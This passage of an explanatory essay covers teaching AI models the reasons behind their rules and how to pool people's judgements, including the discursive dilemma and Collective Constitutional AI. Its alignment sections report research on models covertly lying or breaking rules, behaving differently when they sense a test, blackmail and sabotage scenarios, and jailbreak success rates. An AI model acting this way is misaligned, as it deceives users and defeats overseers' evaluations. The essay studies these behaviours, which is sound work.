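Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning and even grew. The results probably differ because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. Both results would make sense if taught reasons mainly affect how a model interprets later training, and offer little protection when that training rewards behaviour that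 conflicts with them.

Baines and colleagues used an invented setting and openly available models, and they acknowledge that leading companies may use better methods. They also did not compare explained rules with unexplained ones. In a related experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training conversations in which the model demonstrated the desired traits were effective at making them carry over to new situations, so a developer would be unwise to rely on documents alone.

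### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model to consult its rules before it answers. According to Millière, the model first imitates examples whose written reasoning refers to the relevant safety policy. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that has access to the policy. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand.

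Millière calls the method promising, and it comes closer to what he wants than ordinary preference training does. OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained this way, gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer legitimate requests. But in one test, 28% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded, and in a public competition such attempts succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the method.

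In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to reduce covert misconduct, such as lying to users or secretly breaking a rule. They taught models to reason about a short set of principles that prohibited such misconduct and explained why. In 26 tests that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

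Part of this improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested, which would be less useful than learning the reason for the rule. After training, they more often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions also became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware.

Li and colleagues compared their method with training based on the first stage of deliberative alignment. After that training, the misconduct rate was 48% in one model and 14% in the other, compared with 5% and 7% after theirs. They left out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that their method beats the full version.

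### How Anthropic and OpenAI explain their rules

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution partly for Claude to read. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, arguing that the effects of learning a narrow rule can carry over to other situations. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discussed their emotions, even when this didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and that lesson could affect its behaviour everywhere. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions where the stakes are so high that reliability matters more than flexibility, and it explains those too.

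*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is instead primarily for people, so that employees, users and the public can discuss how models should behave. The Model Spec combines firm rules with defaults that users or developers can change, and sets an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Its introduction gives OpenAI's broader goals, including benefiting humanity, but the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put commentary in separate blocks to distinguish it from direct instructions to the model.

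OpenAI writes explicit rules because they make behaviour more predictable and let people tell whether a surprising answer reflects a mistake or a policy. The company also argues that making a model more intelligent won't settle how it should trade one value off against another. But it accepts that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere, and that deliberative alignment doesn't completely solve this.

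The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec brought the two documents somewhat closer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also explained existing principles more clearly and said it was exploring new ways to train models on the values.

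In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still sees a clear contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the contrast may have grown. OpenAI removed sections that encouraged the model to love humanity and be curious, treating them as guidance on style.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The original expense case has the same fault. One passage Mowshowitz quotes does deal with a conflict. If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has made.

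### Whose reasons the model learns

Both companies choose the reasons they teach, and an effective method for teaching reasons can teach almost any reason. The cheese experiment worked for both affordability and attachment to America. Baines and colleagues could teach a model to follow a charter or to maximise profit. Neither result is evidence that one of the values is better, or that anyone besides the researchers would want a model to have it.

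In the expense case, one developer might teach a chatbot that the quiet word is best because people deserve a hearing, and another might teach that it is best because formal reports are expensive for the company. Both chatbots could apply their reasons perfectly in new situations and pass a test of consistency. But if reporting became cheap, the second would start to recommend formal reports for innocent mistakes, which the colleague and many users would find unfair.

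The strongest results come from tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Almost everybody condemns these acts, so a developer hardly needs a survey to justify teaching a model why they are wrong. But people disagree about how far a chatbot should defer to its user and when it should raise a moral concern nobody asked about. Success in the tests doesn't show that the public accepts a company's reasons on those questions.

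A model's agreement with the reasons it was taught isn't good evidence that they will carry over to new situations either. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so they don't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that they got things right. Baines and colleagues' model also praised the charter while mostly ignoring it.

Companies can reply that publishing their reasons at least lets people object to them. Bai and colleagues saw the same advantage in written principles. Somebody who accepts a rule but rejects the reason for it can point out what that reason would imply in other cases. OpenAI says it has changed the Model Spec in response to public feedback, although its own staff write the document and approve the final version. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that society should decide which values AI systems have,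 and that the traits they rewarded were only a starting point for research.

Giving people the chance to object to a reason does not show that they endorse it. Most people who use a chatbot will never read the document behind it, and those who do may approve of a reason without realising what it implies. To find out whether people endorse a reason, a developer would have to show them the unfamiliar cases in which it changes the model's advice and ask whether they still accept the reason.

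## Whether groups agree more on reasons or on conclusions

A chatbot serves people who disagree, so even a developer who knew exactly what each of them endorsed would have to combine their judgements. The developer could have people vote on the advice the chatbot should give, or on the reasons that should guide that advice. The two votes can produce opposite results even when everybody reasons consistently. Which vote is better depends on whether people judge reasons or advice more accurately, and on whether the people affected deserve an explanation.

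### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three people are deciding what a chatbot should say about the expense claim. They agree that the chatbot should recommend talking to the colleague privately if the error is probably innocent and the colleague would probably correct it when asked, but not otherwise.

| | Is the error probably innocent? | Would the colleague correct it? | Recommend a quiet word? |
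|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the group votes two to one for each premise and two to one against the conclusion that follows from them. The chatbot will recommend a quiet word if the developer counts votes on the premises, but not if the developer counts votes on the advice.

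The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They would do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one. A vote on the premises would therefore approve a sacrifice that all three oppose.

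In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List calculates how often majority votes on two premises would conflict with a majority vote on the conclusion in a large group. If every combination of individual judgements is equally likely, they conflict about 25% of the time. The rate in real groups may be higher or lower. If each person independently has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, a conflict is almost certain in a large group, because a majority will accept each premise but only about 36% of people will accept both. If most people reject one of the premises, the votes almost never conflict.

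### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any rule for turning individual judgements into group judgements on at least two separate propositions and on whether both are true. It assumes that each person's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, the person accepts either each proposition or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from their other judgements. No rule can then meet all four of these conditions:

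- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgement.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on people's judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgements are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.

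The table shows why. Two people accept that the error is innocent, two accept that the colleague would correct it, and two accept that these are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat these three propositions alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because it has to deny each premise while accepting that both are true.

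A group can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the conditions. It gives up systematicity if it votes on the premises and works out the conclusion from the results, and anonymity if it lets one person decide. It could also accept only propositions that a large enough majority supports, but this would leave some questions open. List and Pettit show that, with three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then decide nothing, since none of their majorities is larger than two-thirds.

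Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. Discussion sometimes brings a group into such an order, but this isn't guaranteed, so a developer who pools people's judgements has to choose which condition to give up.

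### Which vote is more accurate

If a question has a right answer, a developer might prefer whichever vote is more likely to find it, a vote on the reasons or a vote on the conclusion. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two for a university committee that should give a lecturer a permanent post only if both the lecturer's teaching and research are good enough. Their model assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right about each premise and that mistakes are independent of one another.

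Suppose there are three voters and each is right about each premise 60% of the time. The chance that at least two of them are right about a given premise is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion only when the majority is right about each one, which has a probability of 0.648², or about 42%. A person voting directly on the conclusion gets it right only if they are right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.6², or 36%. The chance that at least two of the three voters do so is about 30%. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

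| The facts | Vote on premises is right | Vote on conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 42% | 30% |
| One premise false | 77% | 85% |
| Both premises false | 88% | 93% |

The vote on the conclusion does better in the last two rows because people can correctly reject a bad candidate for the wrong reasons. A voter who mistakes a good researcher and poor teacher for a poor researcher and good teacher still votes the right way. If each premise is true half the time, the vote on the conclusion is right slightly more often overall than the vote on the premises, by 73% to 71%.

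Voting on the premises is more likely to be right for the right reasons than voting on the conclusion. Whichever premises are true, the majority votes on the two premises are both correct 42% of the time, while most voters are individually right about both only 30% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, conclude that voting on premises is always superior by this standard.

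The difference is greater in larger groups. With 101 voters and both premises true, the vote on premises is right about 96% of the time and the vote on the conclusion less than 1% of the time. Only about 36% of voters accept both premises, so a majority becomes more certain to reject the conclusion as more people vote. As the group grows further, the vote on premises is almost always right, while the majority rejects every candidate, good or bad, when voting on the conclusion. This failure disappears if each voter is right about each premise more than about 71% of the time, because each is then more likely than not to be right about both.

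List describes cases where the advantage reverses. The experts on a space agency's board may be able to tell that a shuttle is unsafe without agreeing on which part is faulty. If they vote on each part separately, every part may pass.

Rubrics could fail in the same way. Suppose 60% of reviewers correctly sense that a chatbot's reply is bad, but 20% blame its tone, 20% a false claim and 20% a missing warning. A majority would reject the reply as a whole, but it would pass every criterion if each fault needed majority agreement. Earlier experiments with critiques found that recognising a poor answer can be easier than explaining what is wrong with it.

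Voting on premises also tempts people to misstate their views. Ben thinks the error was innocent but opposes the quiet word. If he says the error was deliberate, the first premise is voted down and he gets the result he wants. List notes that if everybody cares only about the result and votes strategically, a vote on premises always ends the same way as a vote on the conclusion. People may be more honest when they have to defend their reasons in public, though List treats this as an open question.

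### The case for agreeing on conclusions

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no agreed right answer, so accuracy can't be the test for how to combine people's views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with different values can often live together because they make "incompletely theorised agreements". They agree on the result in a particular case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on fundamental principles.

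List illustrates the appeal of agreeing on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons with a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members care about its beauty, some about its rare species and some about income from tourists. Each reason would be enough by itself to justify protection, but none has majority support. An official declaration that the habitat is protected to honour God's creation could offend atheists who would otherwise have happily supported protection. Demanding a shared reason would put the agreement at risk and wouldn't protect the habitat any better.

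The best-known example from ethics is a US national commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects in the 1970s. The philosophers Albert Jonsen, a member, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, described its discussions in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. The commissioners came from different professions and religious backgrounds but usually agreed on whether a particular kind of research was acceptable. They disagreed about the reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their judgements about cases than of any principle that might justify them.

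However, the same commission also published the Belmont Report, which names respect for persons, beneficence and justice as its three principles for research. So the commissioners could agree on principles that were broad enough to leave the difficult cases open. Anyone who asks the public to approve principles for AI could get the same kind of agreement. Nearly everybody can accept that a chatbot should be fair, including people who would give opposite advice about the expense claim.

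Agreement on cases also has a weakness, because it doesn't settle how to decide new ones. Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so people must know which similarities matter before they can apply an old decision to a new case. If the public agreed only that the user should speak privately to the colleague, that would not be enough for a chatbot to work out what to do about a colleague who had made the same error three times. The agreements Sunstein describes partly avoid this problem because they include a narrow reason, such as "people deserve one chance to correct a mistake".

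### The case for agreeing on reasons

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens who decide basic political questions owe each other reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. A believer may privately support religious freedom because of scripture, but should also be able to defend it to people who don't share that faith. Citizens don't have to agree on everything that leads them to a public reason, so List treats Rawls's view as a compromise between settling every reason and settling none.

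This duty is strongest when a rule restricts or harms somebody. In another of List's examples, three judges all think that a defendant should go to prison, but each thinks the defendant committed a different crime. Two of the three would therefore acquit the defendant of each charge, and few people would think it fair to imprison the defendant. The judges should vote on each charge first, even though their opinions have the same structure as those of the legislators who want to protect the habitat.

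List then changes the question to whether a defendant should get a new trial. Each judge thinks the first trial was flawed, but each identifies a different flaw. Counting votes on the conclusion seems better here, because refusing a new trial after an unfair one is a worse mistake than holding an unnecessary one. The best procedure therefore depends on which mistake would be worse, as well as on how people's opinions are divided.

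The same distinction applies to AI. If users agree that a chatbot should give shorter answers, the developer has little need to know why. But when an AI system helps decide who gets a loan or faces an investigation, the people it decides against deserve a reason they can challenge. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that voting on premises makes such challenges easier, because it puts the grounds for a decision on public record. Someone who knows which premise the system relied on can dispute it.

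### What pooled choices lose

Most developers pool conclusions by using the preference formula to fit one set of scores to many people's choices. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that a single set of scores treats disagreement as if everyone shared one standard, and that training a model to maximize those scores then amplifies the majority's view.

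Giving each answer a single score can lose a lot of information about people's preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Social scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so the formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score. The developer would see a three-way tie, although no individual is indifferent.

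Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models instead, each with a weight. For any two answers, the models that favour the first should hold a share of the total weight that matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example, three equally weighted reward models, one for each ranking, would match every vote exactly. The researchers proved that the number of reward models needed depends on how much error a developer will tolerate, not on the number of people. Cutting the average squared error to a tenth takes at most roughly ten times as many models. A perfect match can be impractically hard to compute, but in their experiments, small sets of reward models matched the division of opinion better than the best possible single reward model.

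This method preserves disagreement about conclusions but doesn't explain it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of individual views could produce the same vote shares. For example, 60% of people might prefer the fairer of two replies, and 60% might prefer the shorter of two others. Those totals don't show how much the two groups overlap, and the discursive dilemma depends on that overlap.

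A developer also has to decide what to do with several reward models. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a chatbot on each, then showing users a range of answers, letting them choose a chatbot, or picking one at random according to its weight. Random selection could make stories and pictures more varied. It would be harder to defend for the expense claim, since one colleague might be formally reported and another only spoken to privately for the same mistake, purely by chance.

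### Asking the public for principles

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, pools principles instead. About 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on the online platform Polis. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

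The voters fell into two groups that disagreed on several important points, including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Caputo criticises the process as majoritarian because it left out the smaller group's distinctive values. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic looked for statements with support in both groups. Its measure roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 95% of an 80-person group and 20% of a 20-person group accept a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the statement scores only 0.19. A statement that 75% of each group accepts has less overall support but scores 0.56.

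Requiring support from both groups prevents the larger group from imposing its most divisive principles, but it also blocks protections that only the smaller group wants. Caputo therefore proposes higher-level principles for when a model should set aside majority opinion, similar to constitutional rights in law. Somebody still has to choose those principles, and a vote is an awkward way to do it because they are meant to limit what a majority can decide.

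People in the project judged each statement separately, so they were voting on premises. This could lead to the discursive dilemma, in which a majority supports every principle but rejects the advice a model gives when it applies the finished constitution. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study also judged whole constitutions very differently from single principles. Caputo adds that a word such as "just" leaves much of the interpretation to the model, so voters may not know what they have approved.

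Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a more specific method in 2024, which they call a moral graph. A chatbot first interviews people about a difficult request and records what each thinks a good answer should take into account. In the expense case, one person might mention whether the colleague has had a chance to explain. Participants then read stories in which someone moves from one of these values to another, and say whether the person has become wiser. Each yes adds an arrow from the old value to the new one. The developer follows the arrows to find the values that people consider wisest for that situation.

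The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

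These results suggest that people may accept a shared set of reasons more readily when the reasons concern a particular situation. But participants rated the process, which isn't the same as agreeing on what the chatbot should say. The outcome could also depend on how convincingly the stories present a change of values as growth. And arrows can form a cycle, as preferences can, and then no value ranks as the wisest.

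### Keeping verdicts and reasons together

Courts can record both conclusions and reasons. Judges vote on the verdict, and the majority usually publishes its reasons. A judge who disagrees with the verdict, or accepts it for different reasons, can write a separate opinion. The court can therefore settle a dispute even when its members don't share a theory, and later judges can see how much they agreed.

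Caputo contrasts two accounts of how judges should use this record. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for principles that fit the most important past decisions, and then choose the interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light. Sunstein would have them start with the most similar cases and rely on narrow principles, because broad ones can justify almost anything. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court appealed partly to the public welfare in allowing a state to sterilise a woman against her will.

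Caputo recommends combining principles and cases for AI. People would choose principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and a language model would generate cases in which those principles apply or conflict. People would then decide each case and explain why. If people who started from different principles chose the same answer, the developer would have found an incompletely theorised agreement. Researchers at the University of Washington have built a collection of cases for a similar purpose, but relied on experts to identify the facts that matter, such as a user's age. Caputo would let the public help identify these facts too. The method is still a proposal, and Caputo says experiments are needed to find out whether it improves a model's behaviour.

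Recording people's reasons could be useful even if they never agreed on them. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want the chatbot to recommend talking privately to a colleague rather than filing a formal report, 50 because the colleague deserves a hearing and 30 because formal reports are expensive. If reports became cheap, those 30 might change their minds. A developer who had recorded only the verdicts would still count 80 supporters, but one who had also recorded the reasons would know to ask those 30 again.
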